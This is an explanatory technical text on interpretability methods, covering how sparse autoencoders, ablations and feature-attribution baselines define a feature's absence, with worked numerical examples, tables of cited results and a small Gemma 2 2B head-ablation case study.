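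For example, suppose an activation is 0 on 60% of inputs and 10 on the rest. If b is the median, 0, the SAE needs only one feature, and its coefficient averages 4. If b is the mean, 4, the SAE needs one feature pointing up and another pointing down, and their coefficients add up to 4.8 on average. If the activation were 10 on 60% of inputs instead, the best b would be 10 and the feature would point down. The feature would then be off when the activation has its larger value, because that value is more common.

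### Low inputs and absent concepts

A feature's pre-activation is its value before the encoder applies its threshold. SAEs differ in which pre-activations they set to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and leaves any pre-activation above it unchanged. TopK keeps only the k largest positive values on each input. The table shows four features on one input.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | TopK keeping one feature |
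|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under TopK, a feature can have the same pre-activation on two inputs but be off on only one, because other features are stronger on that input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature in GPT-2 Small that grows stronger towards the end of the context but is active on only about 40% of tokens, probably because TopK blocks its lower values. Every token has a position, so this feature's zeros can't mean that position is absent. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues looked for features that track position, they measured how far the residual stream extends along each feature's direction rather than its coefficient, since the direction might carry position even below the threshold.

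The L1 penalty also produces zeros. In Dorrell's version of the loss, the penalty is 2λ times the sum of the coefficients, and an input within a distance λ of b activates no feature. Suppose λ is 1 and a feature points straight from b to the input. If the input is 0.8 from b, any positive coefficient adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so the best coefficient is zero. If the input is 3 from b, the best coefficient is 2, which gives a loss of 5, compared with 6 for an exact reconstruction and 9 for leaving the feature off.

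This underestimation is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues largely removed it with a gated SAE, in which one calculation determines whether a feature is on and another estimates its size. The penalty applies only to the first. When the two calculations share weights, the design is equivalent to JumpReLU. The gated SAE estimates active features more accurately, but it still needs a boundary between on and off.

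A coefficient can also be zero when the concept is present. In feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but doesn't fire in some cases where a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S might not fire on "short" if "short" has its own feature. *DECODE* (2026) points out that evaluating features one at a time misses this problem, since each one looks coherent by itself.

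Absorption happens because it lowers the penalty. Suppose the stream represents "starts with S" by adding 1 along one direction, and the word "short" by adding 1 along another at right angles to it. With one feature for each direction, "short" needs two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, a single coefficient of 1.41 gives the same reconstruction, and the "starts with S" feature stays off.

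Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary, no feature fires only when another one is on. So a "labrador" feature can't coexist with a "dog" feature that fires on every dog. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, none of the 14 million pairs formed by about 3,700 features broke this rule on the kind of text used in training, but some did on French, German and code. On French Wikipedia, a feature for French loan words was active every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" fired. Dorrell suggests using such violations as an easily computed sign that a dictionary doesn't fit the text.

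A feature can also fail to activate on its concept for less obvious reasons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features that had clear automated explanations but scored zero for sensitivity on new passages meant to activate them. The test may be at fault for three of these features, because their passages began with the relevant text.

### How the mean decides which features can fire

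Like neurons, features can be dead, with a coefficient of zero on every input. Simon, Adams and Zou trace many of these deaths to the average activation in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, a feature's pre-activation splits into two parts:

pre-activation = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here w is the feature's encoder weight vector and μ is the mean activation. The term w · μ is the same for every input, and the rest varies. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds a constant 10 to the feature's pre-activation, so the feature fires on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so it never fires.

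Tuomi split the totals of MLP neurons in the same way and found that the constant part kept most of the neurons below their thresholds. The model had learned the neurons' weights alongside the mean, but an SAE starts with random weights, so the constant part is initially positive for about half of its features and negative for the rest.

The damage depends on the ratio g, which is the length of μ divided by the length of σ, the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation. The formula for the share of dead features takes four steps:

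1. With random weight vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the constant part follows a bell curve across features. Its standard deviation is the length of μ divided by √d.
2. For a given feature, the varying part roughly follows a bell curve across inputs. Its standard deviation is the length of σ divided by √d.
3. Over N inputs, the varying part reaches at most about C standard deviations, where C is the point that a bell curve exceeds with probability 1/N. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26.
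4. A feature never fires if its constant part is so negative that even this largest value can't lift it above zero.

The √d cancels, which leaves

share of features that never fire = Φ(−C/g)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. When g is 1, the share is 1 in 100,000. When g is 8, it is Φ(−0.53), or about 30%. However large g becomes, the share can't exceed 50%, because half of the features have a positive constant part.

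TopK is stricter, since a feature must also rank among the k largest on at least one input to avoid being dead. For an SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 features, Simon and colleagues derive a dead share of about Φ(2.42 − C/g), which is 97% when g is 8. The few features best aligned with the mean are in the top 64 on nearly every input.

They tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, image, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between g and the share of dead features at the start of training was 0.82 for features that never rise above zero and 0.89 for features that never reach the top k. The ReLU formula predicts too many dead features in layers where rare inputs produce extreme values, because one such input is enough to make a feature fire.

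Before measuring g, the researchers rescaled every token's vector to the same length. Without this step, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61, because tokens with very long vectors inflated the spread and hid the constant offset.

The decoder bias could remove the offset by learning the mean, but it learns slowly. On artificial data with g at 5 or below, it moved about 99% of the way to the mean within 200,000 steps. With g at 30 or more, it moved only 50–70% of the way in two million steps. In three real models with large offsets, it captured less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps. The geometric median may be the best value for the bias, but the bias in a trained SAE can still be far from it. The features that fire on every input then supply the mean, and zeroing one of them removes part of it.

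Centring, which means starting b at the centre of the data, avoids the problem. In the protein model ESM3, it cut the share of dead features at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero, and in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. A centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 biological concepts in ESM3, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192 features.

Even after centring, 73% of features for the genomic model Evo1 were still dead at the start. Almost all of the variation in Evo1's activations lies along four directions, so TopK always selects the features aligned with them. Language models were much less affected. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model in their main comparison.

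### Massive activations and features that cancel

Centring removes an offset that all inputs share, but not a massive activation, which occurs at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how massive activations affect SAEs whose inputs are already centred. In the middle layers of the ten language models they tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

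Researchers trained several SAEs on each of ten models, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when a feature's coefficient was set to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In seven of the ten models, the features that seemed to matter most were the least reproducible.

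An SAE can rebuild one direction in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the first of three coordinates and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One training run might learn the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). With coefficients of 10 each, they contribute (6, 8, 0) and (6, −8, 0), which add up to (12, 0, 0). Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work just as well. Each feature in one run has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each feature in the other, so none of the features recur across the two runs.

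| Change in the first run | Reconstruction | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (12, 0, 0) | 0 |
| One feature set to zero | (6, −8, 0) | 10 |
| Both features set to zero | (0, 0, 0) | 12 |

Zeroing one feature removes half of the signal along PC1 and leaves −8 in a coordinate where the original activation was 0. If the directions were (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, −0.96, 0), zeroing one feature would cause an error of 21.4, more than zeroing both would.

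Delisle and Tan tested which part of the change did the damage by removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that lay outside PC1. This caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, and 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the measured importance therefore comes from disrupting a cancellation, which Li and Janson would count as spoofing.

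Other replacement values don't necessarily solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of the 50 most important features that recur in another run.

| Replacement for a feature's coefficient | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 |
| Random draw at every token | 4.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Random draw of an active value, only where the feature is active | 83.0 | 27.5 | 92.5 |

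Using active values probably helps because a massive activation is nearly constant, so a feature that reconstructs it has a similar coefficient whenever it fires. Replacing one active value with another therefore preserves most of the cancellation. In Gemma-2-9B, where the first principal component explains only 70% of the variance, the choice of replacement value hardly matters.

The type of SAE also matters. TopK limits how many features fire but not how large their coefficients are, so it doesn't favor one feature aligned with PC1 over two that partly cancel. An L1 penalty is lower for the aligned feature, whose coefficient in the example is 12, than for the two features, whose coefficients add up to 20. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less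 than 1%.

### A reconstruction score that hides most of the error

Researchers often judge an SAE by the percentage of variance it explains. If 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component and the SAE reconstructs that component perfectly, it scores 99.9% even if it captures nothing else. Missing a third of the remaining 0.1% lowers the score by only about 0.03 percentage points.

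Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B come close to this example. They explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The variance outside PC1 contains most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another, so researchers usually want the features to describe it.

The proposed correction, PC1 bypass, subtracts each activation's PC1 component before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. For an existing SAE, leaving features aligned with PC1 out of the ranking gave similar reproducibility without retraining.

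Bypass also changes the reconstruction when all features are off to a constant plus the input's own PC1 component, so it is no longer the same for every input. Bypass therefore keeps the massive activation intact when any feature is ablated.

Even with the correction, only 44–68% of all features in the dictionary recur, about as many as before. Much of the variation outside PC1 also remains unexplained. Scores for automated explanations of the top features rose in GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In a test of whether five selected features could switch a model between "is" and "are", bypass raised the success rate from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen.

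### Concepts with two sides

Many concepts, such as the sentiment of a review, have a neutral point in the middle. Coefficients in a standard SAE can't be negative, so a single feature can represent such an axis only if its zero is at one end. Dorrell works out when the best SAE uses a single feature for data that vary along one dimension, assuming a small penalty. It does so if the value is at its minimum more than half of the time. Otherwise, it uses two features that point in opposite directions.

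Suppose the stream records sentiment as −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and 1 for positive. The best SAE depends on the collection of reviews.

| | Mostly neutral reviews | Mostly negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share negative, neutral and positive | 20%, 60%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Decoder bias | 0 | −1 |
| Features | One for positive, one for negative | One, with values of 0, 1 and 2 |
| A positive review after its active feature is set to zero | Neutral | Negative |

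A researcher who wants to make a positive review neutral could do so by zeroing the sentiment feature in the SAE trained on mostly neutral reviews. With the other SAE, the same operation would go past neutral and make the review negative.

Opposed pairs appear in real SAEs, especially among dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that most features active on over 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. A zero in one feature of a pair can therefore mean either that the value the pair represents is near the middle or that the other feature is active. Moving that value to the middle on every input requires zeroing both features.

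Researchers disagree about what these pairs represent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that they come from a failure of optimisation, because the less active partner usually seemed uninterpretable and might only cancel false activations of the other. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the training procedure by removing the directions of all dense features from Gemma 2 2B's layer 25 activations and training a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect.

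The test shows that something in the stream is dense, but not that each feature has a single meaning. Some dense features track position or the next token's first letter. One pair is closely related to the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and setting its direction to the decoder bias lowered that uncertainty. The effect shrank when the researchers held the RMSNorm scaling fixed, so the pair affects uncertainty partly through normalisation.

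Other pairs seem to change meaning with the context. The two halves of one pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. If so, we can't infer anything about a fixed concept from a zero. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found.

### Letting coefficients be negative

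Some newer SAEs allow negative coefficients, which puts zero in the middle of each feature's range. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values and outperformed TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on a set of probing and steering tasks in four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that negative coefficients effectively double a dictionary's capacity without adding parameters.

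*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs in which each feature has a learned dead zone around zero. If the zone runs from −1 to 1, for example, gate values of 3 and −3 turn the feature on with opposite signs, and a value of 0.5 leaves it off. The paper compares these SAEs with ordinary gated SAEs twice as wide, using three kinds of activation in each of two language models. The smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well, and their share of dead features was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

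A feature that can be positive or negative doesn't necessarily represent two opposite concepts. In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between a feature's positive and negative sides, and the same was true of opposed pairs in the ordinary SAEs. One attention feature in Pythia-1B had an education campaign group called Parent Revolution on one side and media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other, so the midpoint between its two sides doesn't represent a neutral concept.

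The signs did matter for interventions, because changing a single signed coefficient pushed the model's behaviour in either direction, while a pair of opposed non-negative features didn't work as a two-way control. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that sharing a direction between two signs mainly saves capacity. Zero in a signed SAE is a midpoint in the geometry of the activations, but researchers still have to check whether it is also a midpoint in meaning.

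### What weak activations mean

A feature with a small positive coefficient is on by definition, but its concept may not be present. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly, between 1.58 and 2.02, on text about international conflict more broadly. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. At activations between 1.94 and 2.82, it also responds to other uses of "shuttle" and to the USS Enterprise, an aircraft carrier that shares its name with a shuttle.

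Weak activations can come from overlap between features. If a feature's encoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction of another feature whose coefficient is 20, the overlap adds 2 to the first feature's pre-activation. A higher threshold would remove this interference, but it would also remove real weak signals, such as the early stages of a position feature that grows steadily through a text. Shrinkage makes signal and interference harder to tell apart, because an L1 penalty can turn a moderate signal into a small coefficient.

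*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* identifies a first-token feature in GPT-2 Small. Its most common nonzero value is between 14.6 and 14.8, but it is active on about 30% of tokens, and a random sample of its activations looks unrelated to the first position. A cutoff of 10 would probably isolate the concept much better than a cutoff of zero.

The same cutoff wouldn't suit other features or other SAEs. Doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that setting a coefficient to 1 may not be an equally strong intervention in two SAEs. A cutoff such as 2 has the same problem. Researchers therefore have to choose a cutoff for each feature by looking at what activates it. For the Space Shuttle feature, the cutoff determines whether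 an article about an aircraft carrier counts as containing the concept.

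## Baselines in feature attribution

A feature attribution method divides a model's output among its features, which here means its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and not SAE features. Usually, the method divides the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference input called the baseline. The baseline therefore defines what it means for a feature to be absent, much as the replacement value does in an ablation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them make such assumptions and that studies should report the ones they make.

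### One formula and several baselines

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is among the most widely used methods. For an input x and a baseline b, it moves in a straight line from b to x and adds up the gradient, which is how fast the output f changes as each feature changes:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

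Suppose f = x₁ × x₂ and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ at any point is the value of x₂ there. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ increases by 2 and x₂ averages 1.5 along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so x₁ gets an attribution of 2 × 1.5 = 3. With a baseline of (1, 1), x₂ averages 2 but x₁ increases by only 1, so x₁ gets 1 × 2 = 2.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
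|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every row applies the formula correctly to the same function and input. Depending on the baseline, the two features get equal credit, either one gets more, or x₁ gets none.

### The objections behind the methods

The earliest attribution maps for neural networks used the gradient at the input and needed no baseline. These maps can miss an input's contribution when the output saturates. If a model outputs x up to a maximum of 1, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, avoids this problem by running the network on a reference input, recording every neuron's activation there, and assigning credit based on the differences from those activations. With a reference of 0, x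 gets a credit of 1.

DeepLIFT passes these differences back neuron by neuron, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can receive different attributions. Integrated gradients avoids this because it depends only on the function. It also handles saturation. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

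Kindermans and colleagues then objected to zero as a default baseline. Their test adds a constant to every input and changes the first layer's biases to cancel it, as in the shift argument for hidden values. Adding 1 to both features above changes the input to (3, 4) and the function to (x₁ − 1) × (x₂ − 1). The output is still 6, but a baseline of (0, 0) now corresponds to (−1, −1) in the original coordinates, so the credits change from 3 and 3 to 3 and 2. With a baseline that shifts with the data, such as the average input, the credits stay the same.

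Under the test, a researcher can't choose a baseline of zero merely because it is zero. They can still use a black image if they work out which numbers represent black. Many image classifiers first subtract the average colour from every pixel, so an input of zeros represents a grey image.

A fourth objection applies to any single baseline. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, so a feature that matches the baseline gets no credit. For example, a black baseline gives a black cat's fur no credit for the answer "cat". *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes expected gradients as averaging the attributions over many baselines, typically drawn from the dataset. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely, the average credits in the example above are 2.5 and 3. Using the average baseline (0.5, 0.5) instead gives 2.625 and 3.125. With expected gradients, the result depends less on any one baseline,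 but it still depends on the choice of dataset, as it does in resample ablation.

### Neutral inputs and undecided outputs

Another way to choose a baseline is to look at the model's output. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that an input is neutral when the model gives the classes equal scores. They search for such inputs on the decision boundary and pick one to suit each example.

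Martino and Tschiatschek apply a similar idea to classifiers with many classes. They define "no information" as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Their method changes the image in small steps to bring the prediction closer to that state, and adds up gradients along the way. On one measure of how well the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the model's confidence, the method had a higher average score than ten other methods on five of six image classifiers. The path can stop before the prediction becomes uniform, and the attributions then explain the difference from the prediction at that point.

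However, an undecided output doesn't guarantee an empty input. A classifier may be evenly split because a picture shows nothing, or because it shows a cat and a dog equally clearly. Using the second picture as the baseline would compare the input with strong conflicting evidence. That comparison is reasonable for explaining why the model chose one class over another, but it doesn't measure what the model would do without the feature.

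### How much the baseline changes the result

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18: a black image, an image of the average colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. To score an attribution map, they added pixels in order of their attributed importance and tracked the model's confidence, then did the same while removing pixels. The score is the difference between the two results, and higher is better.

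The table includes two variants of integrated gradients that replace the straight-line path with a different one. Guided integrated gradients first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients. Spectral integrated gradients, the new method, adds the image's broad structure before its fine detail.

| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
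| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients. A black baseline was the worst choice for two of the three methods and the best for the third. The quality of a baseline therefore depends on the path that leads away from it.

These scores also depend on a second baseline, because the test has to replace the removed pixels with something. Martino and Tschiatschek used blur. The method that scored best on their insertion and deletion tests also follows a path through blurred images, and they suggest that this match may have helped it. One answer is to retrain the classifier on images with the pixels removed, so that it learns to treat the filler as uninformative. Kim and colleagues did this on a smaller dataset, and their method still scored best.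 But retraining produces a new classifier, so the result shows which pixels are useful for learning the task more than which pixels the original classifier used.

### Paths from an empty sentence

In a language model, the usual baseline sets every token's embedding to zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examines the path from this baseline to the full input. In the paper's example, Llama 3.2 1B predicts the word "liberal" to describe a person. The gradient at the full input highlights the word "Columbia" in the prompt, but integrated gradients gives most of the credit to the first few tokens.

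They traced this to the start of the path. When the embeddings were at about 1% of their normal size, the gradients were large and almost entirely at the earliest positions, which they attribute to attention sinks. At intermediate sizes, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The average includes the gradients at all of these points, although the model was never trained on such inputs.

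RMSNorm probably contributes to the problem. It divides its input by the input's root mean square, so it turns both (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) into about (0.85, 1.13). Halfway along the path, the first attention block therefore receives almost the same vectors as at the end. The same change to an embedding also has a larger effect after normalisation when the embedding is small, which would make gradients larger near the baseline.

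Liu and colleagues proposed methods that use only the gradient at the full input. These methods need no baseline, but they measure the effect of changing the input slightly, not of removing part of it. To test them, Liu and colleagues removed the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. This test did need a baseline, because something had to replace the removed tokens. They tried zeros and then padding tokens, which are normally used to fill up short sequences.

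The table shows the fall for three of their twelve combinations of model and task. A larger fall means the method found more important tokens.

| Model and task | Replacement | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | Zero | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | Padding | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | Zero | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
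| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | Padding | 0.29 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 1B, last word of a story | Zero | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B, last word of a story | Padding | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

For translation in Gemma 3 4B, integrated gradients won the comparison when tokens were replaced with zeros but lost it when they were replaced with padding. It may have won partly because the attribution also used zero as its baseline. Switching from zeros to padding also eliminated a large gap between the methods in Gemma 3 1B, but it did not change the ranking in the Llama results.

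The path from zero doesn't seem equally harmful in every model. In the two Qwen2.5 models, integrated gradients scored within 0.01 of a simple method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient at the full input. The evidence that the path itself does harm comes from one example in one model.

### An input that means "hidden"

Ancona and colleagues, cited by Morasso and colleagues, argue that choosing a baseline is awkward because it has to be a value the feature can take. A placeholder therefore looks the same as an ordinary input with that value. For example, a black pixel may represent a missing pixel or one that is actually black.

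Training a model with a special symbol for missing input can avoid this ambiguity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion language model from Guide Labs. During training, each token in a passage is replaced by a mask token with probability t, and the model has to reconstruct the masked tokens. Because t varies between 0 and 1, the model is trained on passages with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their tokens masked.

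Madsen and colleagues attribute an output to a token by replacing the token with a mask and measuring the change in the output's logit. They require explanations to be valid, meaning that they use only the kinds of changes covered in the model's training. Masking meets this requirement, but replacing the token with a zero vector or a random token generally does not.

Ordinary next-token models have no mask token. A padding token is a poor substitute because the model normally can't attend to padding during training, so it never learns what padding should mean in the middle of a sentence. Fine-tuning on masked text can teach the model to handle a mask token, as Madsen and others did in earlier work. But the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the original, the same drawback as with dropout.

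A mask token is also a valid baseline only when it fully replaces a word. Integrated gradients would pass through mixtures of the mask and word embeddings, which do not occur in training. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the whole token.

### Whether a mask is neutral

A mask means that a word is there but hidden from the model. The training loss is lowest when the model gives each possible word its true probability, so a perfectly trained model would respond to a mask by averaging over the words that could be there.

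Suppose the model judges whether a review is positive, and one word is hidden in "The film was ___ good". Given the context, the hidden word has an 80% probability of being "very" and a 20% probability of being "not". The model would answer "positive" with a probability of 95% if the word were "very" and 5% if it were "not".

- With the word masked, the probability is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%.
- The credit to "not" is 5 − 77 = −72 percentage points.
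- The credit to "very" is 95 − 77 = +18 points.

Deleting the word gives a different comparison. If the model gives "The film was good" a 90% probability of being positive, the credits are −85 and +5. Neither method is mistaken, but masking measures how much the model's answer changes when the masked word is revealed, while deletion measures how much it changes when the word is added to a sentence that is complete without it.

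Sarpong and Commey describe the same distinction in general terms. One definition of absence averages over the values a feature could take, given all the others, as a mask does. Another replaces the feature with a reference value, regardless of the others. The two definitions agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence almost never are.

A mask is a neutral baseline in the sense that training hides tokens at random, so a mask is no evidence about which word it covers. But the model can often predict the word from its neighbours. If "York" is masked after "New", the model may fill it in and give the same output, so "York" receives almost no attribution even if the model normally uses it. Backup attention heads cause the same kind of underestimate inside a network when they compensate for a head that has been removed.

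### Gradients as a shortcut to ablation

Researchers also apply attribution to components inside a network, often to save time. Zeroing each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads separately takes 144 runs. One ordinary run and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate all 144 effects at once:

estimated effect = gradient × (replacement value − current value)

This shortcut is called attribution patching. Its formula contains the replacement value, so its results depend on the resting state the researcher has chosen. For example, the function x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) has gradients of 3 and 2 in every row.

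| Change | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ set to 0 | −6 | −6 |
| x₂ set to 0 | −6 | −6 |
| x₁ set to 1 | −3 | −3 |
| x₂ set to 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Both set to 0 | −12 | −6 |
| Both set to 1 | −7 | −5 |

The two components look equally important with a resting value of 0, but the second looks more important with a resting value of 1. The estimates are exact for single components here because f is linear in each component separately, but they fail for the pair because each component's effect depends on the other.

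Madsen and colleagues warn that a gradient can approximate the effect of removing a component only if the model is close to linear over the whole distance of the change, and that users usually cannot tell whether it is. The simplest failure occurs when a component is saturated. If the component's value is h and the next step outputs the smaller of h and 1, then at h = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of any replacement is also zero. That estimate is correct for replacing h with 1.5, which leaves the output at 1, but replacing h with 0 changes the output by −1.

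The size of the error therefore also depends on the resting state. Because the mean has the smallest average squared distance from a component's values, gradient estimates of mean ablation should usually be more accurate than estimates of zero ablation. Averaging the gradient over several points between the current value and the replacement, as integrated gradients does, reduces the error further, but it doesn't help a researcher choose the replacement.

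### One attention head and one feature in Gemma 2 2B

Running the ablation in full removes the approximation but still requires a choice of baseline, which can change the result. In the small May 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B mentioned earlier, zero and mean ablation gave conflicting results about whether an attention head drives an SAE feature for repeated words.

The researcher trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on the residual stream after layer 12. The test used 2,000 sequences in which token A was followed by token B, then a short gap, then A again, so the right continuation was B. One feature responded much more strongly to these sequences than to matched controls. In ordinary text it fires on phrases such as "Never stop. Never break."

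To find the source of this signal, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time, replacing each head's output first with zero and then with its average over the test sequences. The last column is the second result minus the first, in percentage points.

| Head | Change in the feature with zero | Change with the mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% | 64 |
| 0 | −19% | +4% | 23 |
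| 6 | −12% | +1% | 13 |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% | 14 |

The researcher had half drafted a write-up of head 3 as the driver of the feature before trying mean ablation. The result then seemed to disappear, because replacing head 3's output with its average didn't lower the feature, and doing the same for any head changed it by no more than about 14%.

Head 3 writes directly into the stream that the SAE reads. Ignoring indirect effects through the layer's MLP and normalisation, the feature's pre-activation is a sum with one term for each head. Zero ablation removes head 3's term, while mean ablation replaces it with the term that the head's average output would supply. The two results therefore differ by the size of that average term, which is about 64% of the feature's normal activation. This is a simpler possible explanation than the researcher's, which is that the model reacted unpredictably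 because no head had output exactly zero in training.

On this reading, both results are right. Head 3 supplies over half of the feature's activation on these sequences, and its average output would supply slightly more. It is still unclear why the average is so high. The average may contain the repetition signal itself, in which case head 3 does drive the feature. Or the head may write nearly the same vector everywhere, which would raise the feature's activation without providing any information about repetition.

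Which explanation is more likely depends on which positions were averaged. Averaging at the final token alone would preserve a repetition signal in full, but averaging over all positions would dilute it, to about 5% of its size if only one token in 20 is a repetition. A large average term computed over all positions would therefore suggest a constant output.

The two methods sometimes agree, even in this model. When the researcher ablated head 6, a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods. By the same reasoning, head 6's average output contributes almost nothing to that feature, and the head's effect comes from the part of its output that varies.

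The evidence covers only one model, one layer and one size of SAE, with artificial sequences and no resample ablation. The researcher trained two more SAEs with different random seeds, and each had a similar repetition feature among its five highest-ranked features. The researcher reports that the disagreement recurred in both, but the percentages come from a single run.

Larger studies have compared baselines on related questions. Li and Subramani found that zero and mean ablation mostly agreed in five models when they removed whole circuits and measured accuracy. Delisle and Tan showed in several models that the replacement value can change which SAE features seem to matter for the loss. Neither study tested which head drives which feature. The answer to that question may depend more on the baseline, because a head's constant output can make up most of a feature's activation while barely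 affecting the model's accuracy.

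## Claims that a capability has been removed

The choice of replacement value can determine whether an attention head seems to drive an SAE feature. It also affects the claim that a model has lost a capability, such as doing arithmetic or answering questions on a hazardous subject, which matters more in practice. This claim can mean four different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

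| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stopped | The model fails tests that it used to pass | Whether it lost the capability or the edit merely disrupted it |
| The component was necessary | Replacing the component causes failure, and replacing similar ones doesn't | Whether the component serves this task or every task |
| Nobody can read the information from the activations | A newly trained classifier does no better than guessing | Whether another classifier, or another layer, would reveal it |
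| The weights no longer hold it | Retraining restores it no faster than it would teach a model that never had it | Whether another kind of retraining would restore it faster |

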